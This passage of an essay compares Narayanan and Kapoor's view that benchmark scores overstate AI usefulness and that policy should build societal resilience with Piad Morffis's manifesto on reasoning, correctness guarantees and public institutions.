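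The two positions also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that benchmark scores overstate how useful a model is in real work. A model can pass a bar exam, for instance, without being able to do a lawyer's job, much of which is open-ended work that is hard to check. The lack of a guarantee of correctness, which Piad Morffis points to, matters most in this kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy advice is to build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can foresee in detail. That fits Piad Morffis's manifesto, in which he trusts public institutions to set strategies for keeping society healthy and wants independent evaluators to hold them to account. He could accept their view of how AI will spread without giving up anything he has written about reasoning. However, their position is easier to defend than his after the results of 2026, because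 it never depended on models failing at hard problems.
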